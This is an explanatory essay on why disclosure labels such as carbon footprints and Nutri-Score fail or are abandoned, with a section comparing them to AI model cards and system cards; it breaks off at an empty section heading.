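# Why product disclosure labels are abandoned, and what this means for AI documentation

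## How is a disclosure label meant to work, and what is a system card?

A disclosure label is a short, standard statement about a product that helps buyers to judge or compare it. Examples include nutrition panels on cereal boxes, energy ratings on refrigerators and fuel-economy stickers on new cars. Governments tend to use labels when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces the practice in the United States back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Labels are attractive because they don't restrict what makers sell or what buyers buy, and policymakers hope that better information will be enough to improve those choices.

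Many label schemes have ended early or survived in a form too weak to be much use. This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers publish standard documents about their own products. Short "model cards" and longer "system cards" describe what an AI model can do, how its developer tested it and where it fails. These documents don't appear on packaging and few of their readers are shoppers, so they may turn out to have little in common with food labels.

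### Kinds of label

The simplest kind of label gives only a number. For example, the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires chain restaurants to post calories on their menus, but the figure is little help to a diner who does not know how many calories a sensible lunch contains.

A comparative label ranks products on a common scale, as the EU energy label does from A to G. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, notes in *Energy Labelling for Appliances* (2025) that comparative labels are often compulsory and generally appear on every product of a type, including poor performers.

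An endorsement mark is a logo that only products meeting a set threshold may carry, such as Energy Star on efficient appliances. Most of these schemes are voluntary. The marks give little information about the particular model (IEA, 2018). A shopper cannot tell whether an unmarked freezer narrowly missed the threshold, fell far short of it, or was never submitted by its maker.

A warning label instead singles out the worst products. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025) describes Chile's version, in force since June 2016, which puts a black octagon, like a stop sign, on any packaged food that exceeds set limits for calories, sugars, sodium or saturated fat. One packet can carry four octagons.

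Food researchers also distinguish labels that only give figures from labels that interpret them, as a letter grade or an octagon does. The Global Food Research Program (2026), a food policy research group, judges that the best evidence favours labels that are simple, interpretive and compulsory.

A single labelling scheme is often compulsory for some products and voluntary for others. According to Natural Resources Canada's *What does the EnerGuide label mean?*, Canada's EnerGuide label, which gives an appliance's yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours, is compulsory for refrigerators and dishwashers but voluntary for furnaces and water heaters. Britain has had a voluntary "traffic light" label for food since 2013, which uses red, amber and green for fat, sugar and salt and appears on roughly three-quarters of packaged products. Under the economic theory of unravelling, buyers think so badly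 of sellers who don't disclose that nearly every seller ends up disclosing without a law. Weil, Graham and Fung object that disclosure can cost a firm more than it brings in. A maker who regrets joining a voluntary scheme can also remove the label.

### Two routes to an effect

A label can change what people consume in two ways. Buyers can choose differently, or makers can change the product because the label will reveal its qualities, which the food trade calls reformulation. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) includes both routes in a simulation of the English population, using evidence from Chile. After Chile introduced octagonal warning labels, the energy in food purchases fell by 8.3% and the energy content of the products fell by 3.9%.

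Rebolledo and colleagues looked more closely at how manufacturers responded. They photographed packaged food in Santiago supermarkets between 2015 and 2020, then applied the law's final and strictest limits to each year's best-selling products. The share exceeding at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. Among liquids it fell from 51.9% to 26.1%, while the sugar content of candies barely changed.

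The government had tightened the limits in three steps, lowering the sugar limit for solid food, for example, from 22.5 to 10 grams per 100 grams, and the products changed more as the limits fell. The study had no comparison group, however, and the same law restricted advertising to children and banned the sale of labelled foods in schools, so the changes cannot be attributed to the octagons alone.

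Reformulation helps even people who never look at the label, but makers need a reason to do it. A warning gives them one, since a product whose recipe is under the limit doesn't have to carry the octagon. A bare number sets no such limit. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 39 articles and found that labels with an intuitive message led makers to reformulate, while figures without guidance did not. Compulsory schemes also had larger and more consistent effects than voluntary ones.

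### The action cycle

A disclosure label is meant to work through a chain of events that Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call the "action cycle". They compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American, and studied eight in depth. The cycle begins when a maker publishes information. Buyers then have to notice it, understand it and act on it. The maker has to notice that buyers are behaving differently, work out why, and improve the product in the way the policymakers wanted. If any step fails, even an accurate label may have no useful effect.

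Fung and colleagues' model case is Los Angeles County, which has graded restaurants for hygiene since 1997. Inspectors check about a hundred things, from food temperature to rodent droppings, and the restaurant's grade of A, B or C appears on a card at the entrance. The card meets the three conditions they list for buyers to use information. It is valuable to diners because they want to avoid food poisoning. It fits the way they already choose a restaurant, because they see it at the door before they order. It is also easy to understand because it uses the same letter grades as schools. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, which their owners would easily notice. The studies available in 2007 suggested that kitchens had become cleaner and that fewer people were going to hospital with food-related illness.

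The same conditions explain why some labels fail. Since 1983 US employers have had to tell workers about hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but the data sheets are so technical that workers in one test understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understands the sheet may have no other job to go to. The colour scale for terrorist threats that the US government introduced in 2002 was simple enough, but while a diner can avoid a restaurant with a C, citizens on a day of raised alert had little to go on except advice to stay watchful.

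The maker's half of the cycle can fail just as easily. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising when sales of a sugary brand fall. Car makers cannot respond quickly to a bad safety rating because their design cycles last three to four years. Fung and colleagues studied eight policies in depth and judged that only two, restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting, had become deeply embedded in the decisions of both sides.

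People and organizations can also respond to disclosure in ways that defeat its purpose. Shoppers might switch to biscuits with less fat and then eat more of them. Hospitals that must publish some of their results may avoid the sickest patients, and some factories have cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimate it.

Two features of the cycle are important for technical subjects. One is the intermediary, someone who reads disclosures on behalf of others. Few American mortgage applicants consult the lending data that banks have had to disclose since 1975, but community groups and regulators have used it to press banks over racial discrimination. The other is anticipation. Some chemical companies that had to report toxic emissions began cutting them before the press or the public reacted, so a company's fear that people will read a disclosure can sometimes have the same effect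 as people reading it.

### Four fates

People mean different things when they say that a label "failed" or "was abandoned". A scheme *stopped after launch* if its label appeared on products before the owner withdrew it, as when the supermarket chain Tesco dropped the carbon footprints from its own goods. Researchers can examine the costs and sales figures from such schemes.

A scheme *shelved before adoption* leaves only plans and forecasts, and it can be hard to say when it was shelved. The British government opened a consultation on replacing the traffic light label in July 2020. More than five years later, Evans and colleagues still described the government as considering alternatives.

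Other labels are *weakened while still in use*. They convey less than they once did because makers learn to game them, firms gain influence over the regulator, or products and science change and the label does not. This happened to corporate accounts in the United States. Executives moved expenses off the balance sheet while appearing to disclose everything, until companies such as Enron collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Congress then closed some of the loopholes. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. Those that improved had well-organised groups representing users, benefits for at least some disclosers, and content that people could understand.

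Finally, a label may be *kept but ignored*. The chemical data sheets are an example, as were the terror alert colours when Fung and colleagues wrote about them. An ignored label can be accurate, and it may last a long time because it bothers nobody, so a scheme's survival is weak evidence that it works.

### From model cards to system cards

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. The researchers observed that people who adopted models had no standard way to learn where the models failed. For instance, commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after companies had put the systems into use. The researchers suggested that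 a document of one to two pages accompany each released model.

Writers on AI often liken model cards to nutrition labels, but the two are only loosely connected. Mitchell and colleagues credit warning labels on food and toys as the inspiration for the card's list of unsuitable uses. They also point to the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. The "nutrition labels" they mention are a separate proposal for describing the datasets used to train models.

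The card has nine parts: basic details of the model, its intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results mattered most, because the group wanted developers to break them down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. Their example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, recommends uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures and rules out judging emotions. It also shows that the program was unusually likely to detect smiles on older men who were not smiling, which an overall average would have hidden.

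Mitchell and colleagues hoped for a wide readership, from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, and expected readers to compare one model with another. They acknowledged that the card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They suggested outside audits as a complement. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then adopted the format, and Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, call it the primary way of documenting AI models. They add that its users are often developers themselves.

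A system card covers more than the model. The model inside a chatbot comes with filters, instructions, connections to other software and an interface, and many risks arise from the combination. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the idea on these grounds. Meta's own 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see.

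The name now belongs chiefly to the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their major models. The developer writes the report. Judging by the 2025 cards that Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe, it typically covers:

- what the system can do and where its limits lie;
- safety tests, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- resistance to prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that the model reads;
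- for some models, tests by outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, for example of how far the model can act on its own.

Anthropic ties its tests to its own policy on dangerous capabilities. Google publishes similar material in model cards, and Microsoft does so in transparency notes.

Unlike the product labels, a system card has no letter grade, threshold or warning symbol. It looks more like a company's annual accounts, which most investors learn about through brokers and analysts, than like the hygiene grade in a restaurant door. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), who propose their own format in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, credit system cards with bringing social and ethical risks into the open. But they also found that the cards are mostly qualitative and take a lot of resources to maintain, and rated them "low" for comparing one system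 with another, a step below model cards.

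## What did it cost to put a carbon footprint on every product?

Tesco hoped to print a carbon footprint on everything it sold, showing the total greenhouse gas emissions each product causes over its life, from raw materials to disposal. It labelled 500 products, found that each took months of work, and gave up after five years.

### The pledge and the first labels

In a speech in January 2007, Tesco's chief executive, Sir Terry Leahy, promised to put a carbon footprint on every product. According to The Independent's *Tesco invests £500m to create 'green consumer revolution'*, he wanted each product to carry its "carbon calorie" value, as food carries nutritional figures. Tesco sold 70,000 items around the world, and Leahy gave no date for labelling them.

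Tesco promised less than many people later remembered. TABLE's *Tesco at Forum for the Future* summarises the promise as a plan to "start looking at" how to label its 70,000 products, while Packaging Gateway's *Tesco ditches carbon labelling plan* gives the target as 50,000 own-brand products.

Tesco worked with the Carbon Trust, a company that the British government had set up in 2001 to help organisations cut their emissions. The Trust's carbon label had first appeared in 2007, on packets of Walkers cheese and onion crisps. In spring 2008 Tesco tried it on 20 of its own products: orange juice, potatoes, light bulbs and laundry detergents. Researchers later used sales of the detergents to test whether shoppers responded to the label. StrategicRISK's *UK's biggest supermarket trials Carbon Trust label* reported that ERM, a consulting firm, helped Tesco with the measurements and that the Carbon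 Trust verified them.

The label gave the footprint in grams, along with the Carbon Trust's endorsement and a commitment to reduce the figure. Some labels added a tip or a comparison with similar products. *Tesco tries out carbon labels*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gives 260 grams for a 250 ml glass of Tesco's orange juice from concentrate and about 360 for freshly squeezed juice. David North, Tesco's community and government director, called the labelling a pilot and admitted that people did not agree on "every piece of data".

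### How to calculate a footprint

An analyst first chooses a unit, such as one glass of juice or one load of washing, and then sets the system boundary, which defines the activities to count. For a jar of peanut butter, the Monitor asked whether the footprint should include the fertiliser used on the peanut field, the energy used to mould the jar and the printing of its label. An analyst could also include the construction of the jar factory.

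Next, for each activity inside the boundary, the analyst needs a quantity, such as litres of diesel, and an emission factor, such as the gas released per litre. Multiplying the two gives the activity's emissions. The analyst then converts gases other than carbon dioxide (CO2) into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming, and adds everything up. In 2009 a kilogram of methane counted as 25 kilograms of CO2.

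Collecting the quantities takes the most time. The Carbon Trust and its partners published a standard method, PAS 2050, in October 2008. The method requires companies to gather their own data on every process they own or control, and lets them use databases of typical values for much of the rest. But most of a product's emissions can come from outside the company. PepsiCo directly controlled only 30% of the emissions from its Walkers crisps, and the rest came from farmers, packaging makers and others.

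The analyst then adds the emissions after the sale. A 100-watt bulb uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity over 1,000 hours, and Tesco gave its footprint for that time as about 54 kilograms. If all of this comes from electricity, each kilowatt-hour causes 0.54 kilograms. A 20-watt energy-saving bulb uses 20 kilowatt-hours over the same time, which would account for nearly 11 kilograms of its footprint of about 12. So making, transporting and disposing of the efficient bulb added only around one kilogram.

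Light bulbs are an easy case because everyone uses them in much the same way. The footprint of other products depends on what the buyer does. Tesco found that washing clothes at 30°C instead of 40°C saves 160 grams of CO2 per load, and that air-drying them instead of tumble-drying can save over 2,000 grams. Most of the footprint of its King Edward potatoes came from cooking them, and baking took more energy than boiling. Brewing accounts for about 70% of the footprint of a cup of black coffee, and considerably more if the drinker is wasteful. The maker has to assume a typical drinker, so the figure on the packet is wrong for anyone who brews differently.

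The method used to calculate a footprint matters as much as the buyer. Forecourt Trader reported that the first Walkers label showed 75 grams. Two years later, Walkers announced that the crisps' footprint, calculated under PAS 2050, had fallen from 85 grams to 80. The change of method had apparently added 10 grams to the starting figure, twice the reduction Walkers announced. A shopper who remembered the original label would have thought the footprint had risen.

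Some of these choices also favour particular producers. PAS 2050 leaves out the emissions from making machinery and buildings, which understates the footprint of goods from highly mechanised factories relative to handmade goods. Bolwig and Gibbon (2009), in *Emerging product carbon footprint standards and schemes and their possible trade impacts*, report that 15 of 17 experts consulted on the standard wanted to include these emissions, at least in principle. The standard omitted them partly because including them would have been too costly and complex. Bolwig and Gibbon also found that other schemes set different boundaries on which emissions to count, and that several did not explain theirs, so footprints from different schemes could not safely be compared.

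### Three hundred years of work

By December 2011 Tesco had measured the carbon footprints of over 1,100 products, a project that ASU News' *Tesco and the Sustainable Consumption Institute join The Sustainability Consortium* (2011) called the largest of its kind by any retailer. The next month The Grocer reported that Tesco was dropping its carbon label, which about 500 products had carried.

Tesco said it dropped its carbon labels because researching each product took "a minimum of several months' work" and other supermarkets had not joined in. "We expected that other retailers would move quickly to do it as well," said Helen Fleming, its climate change director. Because so few products were labelled, shoppers had little to compare.

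Tesco footprinted 1,100 products in the five years after Leahy's speech, or 220 a year. At that rate, 70,000 products would have taken about 300 years, and even the smaller target of 50,000 would have taken more than 200. Labelling was slower than footprinting, though it sped up from 80 new labels in the first year to around 150 a year afterwards. Companies using the label also promised to cut the product's footprint within two years, so it had to be measured again.

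Reliable figures on cost are scarce. Bolwig and Gibbon asked the operators of 14 footprinting schemes what one product cost to assess, and only three gave full answers:

| Scheme | Cost of one footprint |
|---|---|
| First (farm products) | €2,500 to €6,000 |
| Second (food and manufactured goods) | $5,000 to $15,000, but $70,000 or more for complex products |
| Third | $5,000 to $10,000 |

Verification was extra, and one scheme charged €1,500 to €5,000 per product for certification. At $5,000 to $15,000 each, 70,000 footprints would have cost $350 million to $1 billion. This is only a rough guide to the cost Tesco faced, because later products in a category are cheaper than the first and annual updates cost considerably less than a new assessment.

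Tesco's two reasons were connected, since the cost that discouraged Tesco also helps explain why its rivals stayed out. The Co-operative Group, another British retailer, developed its own tool with Manchester University, researched 15 products and decided that the method was impractical for mass use. In France, the supermarket group Casino planned to label 3,000 of its own products but had labelled only 160 by 2009, even though its scheme had no independent verification.

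Marshalls, a British maker of paving and other landscaping products, did label a whole range, publishing footprints for all 503 of its domestic products. It probably helped that one firm made them all and that many had similar ingredients, whereas Tesco's products had little in common.

### What the defenders said

The Carbon Trust said that it was disappointed but that the label was healthy. Foodservice Footprint's *Tesco carbon labels come unstuck* reported that more than 100 companies were using the label on £3 billion of goods. The Ecologist's *Is there a future for carbon footprint labelling in the UK?* quotes the Trust as saying that companies had licensed it in 19 countries.

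The £3 billion is the value of labelled goods, and it doesn't show that anyone bought them because of the label. It also includes products sold between businesses, such as cement. A Carbon Trust press release, which World of Renewables reposted, included a forecast that sales of labelled goods would reach £15.2 billion by 2015. The Trust was promoting its own scheme, and the forecast predates Tesco's withdrawal.

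A better argument is that footprinting helped companies find waste. Walkers, the usual example, promised to cut the footprint of its crisps by 3% in two years, and reported a cut of 7% and savings of more than £400,000. The Carbon Trust said the public commitment on the packet provided the necessary "focus". Walkers also began meeting its main suppliers every three months to share ideas on carbon, according to a Carbon Trust interview published by the Carnegie Council (2009). The bread maker Kingsmill said the scheme helped it cut emissions by 20%.

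It's less clear that Walkers needed a footprint to make these savings. BakeryandSnacks' *Walkers crisps cut carbon footprint to retain carbon label* (2009) lists a percentage for each source of the reduction. These add up to exactly 100, so they are almost certainly shares of the total saving, although the article describes some of them as cuts in energy use. On that reading, 41% of the saving came from factory gas, 37% from factory electricity, and the other 22% from lighter boxes, potato transport, packets and distribution. More than three-quarters therefore came from Walkers' own factories, where it already paid the energy bills, so an ordinary energy audit might have found much of the saving.

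Walkers could also spread the cost over unusually high sales. A footprint costs about the same whether the product sells well or badly, and Walkers was selling 10 million packets of its core crisps a day, so even an expensive assessment added almost nothing to the price of each packet. Most of the 70,000 items in a supermarket's range sell in far smaller numbers, and their makers have less to gain from cutting each one's emissions by a few grams.

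### Japan and France

The Japanese government had similar difficulties despite having more resources. Its economy ministry, METI, launched a voluntary pilot in 2009 with three other ministries, after 30 companies had put trial footprints on 54 products. To make the figures comparable, METI wanted each industry to agree on rules for its type of product, which a committee then had to approve. By October 2009, METI had received applications for 49 types of goods and services, and the committee had approved rules for three: Japonica rice, canola oil and washing powder.

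The pilot ended in March 2012 with 495 approved products from about 100 companies. CFP Japan's *Outcome and Evaluation of CFP Pilot Project by Japanese Government* lists food, clothing and office supplies among the larger categories. Products that use energy, which have complex supply chains, were rare. An industry association, JEMAI, took over the programme the following month and changed it to make it more cost-effective. The total eventually passed 1,000 products, which was respectable for a voluntary scheme but a small fraction of what one large supermarket stocks.

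JEMAI (2015) planned to combine the carbon footprint label in 2017 with EcoLeaf, an older programme of detailed environmental declarations that cover more than carbon. According to Reccessary's *Carbon Labeling in Japan*, the footprint scheme stopped accepting new applications on 31 March 2020, and existing labels were to end in March 2025, with EcoLeaf as the replacement.

France tried to solve Tesco's other problem, that its rivals had not joined in, by making everyone take part. In 2009 its government planned to phase in compulsory environmental information, including carbon content, on mass-market goods from January 2011. In a 2009 Gallup survey, 78% of French respondents wanted compulsory carbon labels.

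Forcing rivals to join by law doesn't supply the missing data. Bolwig and Gibbon thought the French scheme was unlikely to take full force until well after 2011, because footprints would stay expensive until comprehensive databases were available.

### Footprints without labels

Footprinting continued after Tesco's decision. In *On reflection*, an undated Foodservice Footprint article from a few years later, the consultant Simon Hann describes the work as going on "behind closed doors". Companies use it to find which parts of their operations emit most, and no longer try to measure every product.

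Darran Messem of the Carbon Trust said that his team would now model all of a manufacturer's drinks together, which brought the cost per product down from thousands of pounds to pounds. The Carbon Trust sells this service, but the claim is plausible because the products in a range share most of their data. Better databases also lower the cost, and Japan's pilot left behind one with about 1,200 emission factors.

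A cheaper model that relies on shared or typical values can show that packaging matters more than transport, but it may not be able to show which of two similar juices has the smaller footprint. Nicky Chambers, another consultant, called it "incredibly expensive" to do an analysis good enough for that. By 2009, one French scheme already covered 800 categories of product using only published data, but it let shoppers compare only categories, not competing brands. So cheaper footprints have not necessarily made it easier to produce the label Leahy wanted.

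Japan's recent policy shows that the figures are now used by businesses and public bodies. The guidelines METI (2023) issued in March 2023 list their intended readers as companies that calculate footprints, the consultants and software firms that help them, verifiers, financial institutions, and businesses and public bodies that want to buy greener goods, but not shoppers. A company that must report the emissions from its purchases can add its suppliers' footprints to its own accounts, so the figure is useful even if no customer ever sees it. In 2025 Japanese food companies were still testing footprint guidelines to find out whether small firms could follow them.

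The figures are harder to check once they are no longer public. When Tesco dropped its carbon labels, Douglas Parr of Greenpeace UK said that publishing the figures had offered "some independent scrutiny" and warned that people might start to question how robust Tesco's measurements were, Fruitnet reported.

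## Why did companies and governments give up on Nutri-Score?

Nutri-Score is a front-of-pack label that grades food from A (dark green) to E (red). France launched it in October 2017, and Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland later adopted it. Food companies choose whether to print it. In May 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, promised a compulsory front-of-pack label for the whole EU, and many people expected it to choose Nutri-Score. The Commission has still not proposed a label, and several large companies have taken Nutri-Score off some of their products. In *Nutri-Score*, a food trade website's review of the arguments, Bambridge-Sutton (2026) called a compulsory EU version "a lot less likely" than it once seemed.

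The label is still common, particularly in France. Santé publique France, the country's public health agency, estimates in *Signing of the Nutri-Score decree* that participating brands made up 62% of sales volume in 2024, and that their share had grown steadily since the launch. So "giving up" here means that some companies, including Switzerland's largest food firms, dropped the label, and that governments failed to make it compulsory.

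### From nutrients to a letter

A Nutri-Score costs far less to work out than a carbon footprint. The maker needs only the nutrition table that is already on the packet and some details from the ingredients list. The calculation uses the amounts in 100 grams of a food, or 100 millilitres of a drink, and has three steps:

1. Add up points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt. The more the product contains, the more points it gets.
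2. Add up separate points for protein, fibre, and fruit, vegetables and pulses.
3. Subtract the second total from the first and look up the letter. Lower is better.

Under the current formula, most solid foods get an A if they score 0 or less and an E if they score 19 or more. Drinks have a stricter scale, on which a score of 10 or more gets an E and only water can get an A.

Nutria's *Mis on su lemmiktoote skoor?*, an unofficial Estonian website that calculates scores for products on sale there, gives an E to a lemonade with 9.2 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. The sugar adds 8 points and the energy 3, and the lemonade has almost no protein, fibre or fruit to offset these, so its total is 11. Milk with 2.5% fat gets a B. Its energy, natural sugar and saturated fat add roughly 8 points, but its protein subtracts 7, leaving 1.

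For most solid foods, protein stops counting once the first total reaches 11, so a maker can't cancel out a lot of sugar by adding milk powder.

Outsiders can check most of this, which they could not do with Tesco's footprints. Nutria has scored more than 2,200 products without the manufacturers' help, although it had to estimate fibre and fruit content when these weren't on the packet.

The scientists behind the label have since revised the formula to match newer dietary advice. Santé publique France expected 30% to 40% of products to change score. Olive oil went up from C to B and some oily fish improved, while salty and sugary foods did worse. Drinks with artificial sweeteners could no longer get a B. Milk, drinkable yoghurt and plant-based drinks moved from the scale for solid foods to the scale for drinks, which caused most of the trouble.

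The switch to a new formula made scores harder to compare. France gave companies two years from March 2025 to make the change, so until March 2027 products on the same shelf may carry letters calculated with different formulas. Companies can mark the new scores with a "new calculation" box, but they don't have to.

### Three Swiss companies leave

Migros, Switzerland's largest retailer, announced on 21 May 2024 that it would drop Nutri-Score, three years after introducing it. It did so near the end of a press release about a reorganisation and 150 job cuts. Migros (2024) listed the label with a meal delivery service and part of its electronics range among the things it was giving up, because "the benefits are too small in relation to the high costs".

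Migros published no figures for the costs or the benefits. Calculating the score costs little, so the expense presumably came from changing and maintaining the packaging of its very large own-brand range. Swissinfo's *Nestlé scraps Nutri-Score food label in Switzerland* reports that Migros also complained about the effort of adding the label to its packaging and thought too few shoppers knew what the label was.

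The dairy group Emmi followed within days. The Swiss Times' *Emmi also pulls the plug on Nutri-Score* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that other makers of milky coffee drinks had not adopted the label, "so comparability is not possible". She added that European countries had not agreed on a common way to apply it. Emmi first said it would leave the label off new products and keep it on existing ones for the time being, but later removed the label from its Caffè Latte range too.

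Tesco had made the same complaint about its rivals. Emmi may have had another reason. The revised formula had just moved flavoured milk drinks to the stricter scale, where a sweetened iced coffee would probably have scored worse. The spokeswoman did not mention this, but said that neither Migros's decision nor the political debate had influenced Emmi.

That debate had turned against the label. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament had approved a motion asking the government to regulate its use more closely. Critics complained that Coca-Cola Zero scored better than apple juice. The Federal Consumer Affairs Commission (EKK, from its German initials), which advises the Swiss government, traced the motion to the fairly poor scores of some Swiss products. In June 2024 the commission urged the government not to make it harder for the label to spread (EKK, 2024). At the end of 2023, nearly 100 companies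 were using the label in Switzerland on at least some of their products.

Some companies were still adopting Nutri-Score. On 31 May 2024, ten days after Migros's press release, the kiosk chain Valora announced that it would put the label on its own brands (The Swiss Times, *Valora introduces Nutri-Score for own brands*, 2024). Aldi, Lidl and Danone also used it in Switzerland. But Coop, the other big Swiss supermarket chain, had never gone beyond a trial, and Nestlé was now the only major Swiss food producer still using the label. Nestlé had introduced it in 2019 and extended it to its whole Swiss range. In May 2024 the company said it wanted to see more of the label on the shelves.

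A year later Nestlé changed its mind and decided to remove Nutri-Score from eight brands sold only in Switzerland, including Cailler chocolate, Thomy sauces and Henniez mineral water, in stages from mid-2025 to the end of 2026. The company said that in its product categories, "Today we are practically the only ones still carrying the Nutri-Score." It attributed this to companies that never took part, large companies that had pulled out, and fading political support.

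Bad scores can't fully explain this decision, because plain mineral water is the only drink that gets an A. Nestlé also kept the label on brands it sells in several countries, and said it still supported Nutri-Score across Europe.

### Why silence did not look bad

If the theory of unravelling were right, Nutri-Score would have spread by itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the theory in 1981.

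Suppose that products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no product has a label, buyers expect the average and pay 50 for everything. A maker whose product is worth 90 gains 40 by labelling it, and every maker whose product is worth more than 50 gains something. Once those makers use labels, buyers expect an unlabelled product to be worth between 0 and 50, so they pay only 25 for it. Now makers whose products are worth between 25 and 50 gain by labelling too. This repeats until only the worst product has no label, without any law requiring labels.

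The argument assumes that labelling is free, that labels are truthful, and that buyers understand what a missing label implies. Nutri-Score nearly meets the second assumption, since anyone with the packet can roughly check the letter. But printing it costs money, and many shoppers probably don't think about a missing letter.

If each label costs 10, in the same units as price and quality, a maker labels a product only when its quality minus 10 is more than the price of an unlabelled one. Makers therefore label only products whose quality is above *t*, the level at which the two are equal.

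If all buyers distrust silence, they assume an unlabelled product has the average quality of the unlabelled group, *t*/2. The two options are equal when *t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* is 20. If no buyers distrust silence, they keep paying 50 for unlabelled products, so *t* − 10 = 50 and *t* is 60. If half of them do, the price is midway between *t*/2 and 50, so *t* − 10 = *t*/4 + 25 and *t* is about 47.

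| Buyers who distrust silence | Price of an unlabelled product | Products with a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | Quality above 20 | 80% |
| Half | About 37 | Quality above about 47 | 53% |
| None | 50 | Quality above 60 | 40% |

Even when every buyer is suspicious of unlabelled products, a fifth of products stay unlabelled because a label would cost more than it would add to the price. When no buyer is suspicious, the makers of the worst products gain the most from leaving off the label. For example, a product worth 5 sells for 50. The maker of a product worth 55 also leaves off the label, although the product is better than average, because the label would cost 10 and raise the price by only 5.

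Buyers' suspicion also depends on how common labels are, since people are unlikely to wonder about an unlabelled product if most products are unlabelled. Suppose, as an illustration, that the share of buyers who distrust unlabelled products always equals the share of products with a label. In the first row of the table, 80% of products have one. If only 80% of buyers are now suspicious, unlabelled products sell for more, and labelling is profitable for only 67% of products. That lowers suspicion again, and the share of products with a label falls to 60%, then 57%, and settles at about 55%. Each maker that drops the label makes dropping it slightly more attractive to the others. The decline stops because the makers of the best products still earn more with a label than without.

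When companies drop the label, the remaining labels also become less useful for comparison, as Emmi pointed out. If a shop sells ten iced coffees and all have a letter, a shopper can compare 45 pairs. If five drop the label, only 10 pairs are left, so losing half the labels removes more than three-quarters of the comparisons. Emmi could not fix this by itself, however good its own score was.

Nestlé's account of its decision fits this pattern well, since the company blamed both the companies that had never adopted the label and those that had dropped it. But the Swiss case is weak evidence, because only three large companies left and one of them denied that it was following another. The label was also losing political support at the time, so any of the three might have left anyway.

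### Leaving when the score gets worse

Danone's withdrawal was more clearly about its scores. The French dairy company was one of the first to adopt Nutri-Score, in 2017, and had supported making it compulsory across the EU. In September 2024 it began removing the label from its drinkable dairy products and plant-based drinks, including Actimel and Alpro.

*Why Danone says goodbye to the Nutri-Score* (Van Rompaey, 2024) reported that the drinkable version of Hi-Pro, a high-protein yoghurt, fell from A to C under the revised formula, while the spoonable version kept its A. Danonino drinking yoghurt got a D, while the spoonable version got a B. Actimel fell from A to B or D, depending on the variety.

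The worked example roughly shows Danone's incentive to drop the label. Suppose that half of all buyers distrust products without a label, and a new scoring formula cuts a product's stated quality from 60 to 40. With the label, the maker now earns 30, which is 40 minus the label's cost of 10. Without it, the product sells for about 37. The label was worth using before the revision, but the maker would now earn about 7 more by dropping it.

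Danone said it objected to the formula, which now gave different letters to drinkable and spoonable yoghurts with similar contents. The company thought this would confuse shoppers, and it argued that the new scores were out of line with European dietary guidelines. In FoodNavigator's *Why is Danone removing Nutri-Score?*, Alexander Anton of the European Dairy Association said that people drink milk for nourishment more than for thirst. He noted that soup still counted as a food, that shops display bottled yoghurts next to the pots, and that regulations prevent makers from changing the recipes of many dairy products.

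Serge Hercberg, the nutrition professor whose research team developed Nutri-Score, replied that the old scores had been wrong. Some drinkable yoghurts and sweetened milks contain 10 to 13 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, about as much as soft drinks, but the scale for solid foods had given them an A or a B. He also argued that drinkable and spoonable yoghurt are not equivalent. People tend to eat spoonable yoghurt at the end of a meal, while the drinkable kind is a snack that appeals to children, and the label's scientific committee had found that liquid yoghurt did not show the same health benefits.

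Green Queen's *‘Major Inconsistency’: Danone Removes Nutri-Score Label from Dairy & Plant-Based Milk Packaging* quotes a more pointed reply from his team, EREN. EREN said that only sweetened drinkable yoghurts had received worse scores, and that Danone's real motive was fear of losing sales. It suggested that Danone reduce the sugar instead.

EREN was right about the large drops in grade but overstated its case. Milk has no added sugar, yet skimmed and semi-skimmed milk fell from A to B, and whole milk from B to C. Still, an unsweetened drink that falls from A to B keeps a green label, and its maker would be unlikely to abandon the scheme over that. Danone also had a fair point that a shopper choosing between a pot and a bottle wants to compare them. But that shopper would still have learned more from letters on both products, even on different scales, than from a letter on only one.

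Danone kept the label on spoonable products that still scored an A or B and removed it from those that now scored worse. If enough companies do this, most of the labels left in shops will show good scores. Shoppers might then conclude that food in general scores well, or that a B is mediocre.

Oberlé (2026), in the campaigning blog post *Nutri-Score*, says Kellogg's and the organic brand Bjorg also removed the label from some products after the same revision. Ferrero, Coca-Cola, Mars and Lactalis have always refused to use it. The scientists had to correct the formula to stop sugary drinks from getting flattering scores, but the makers of those drinks were free to drop the label if they did.

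### The EU label that never arrived

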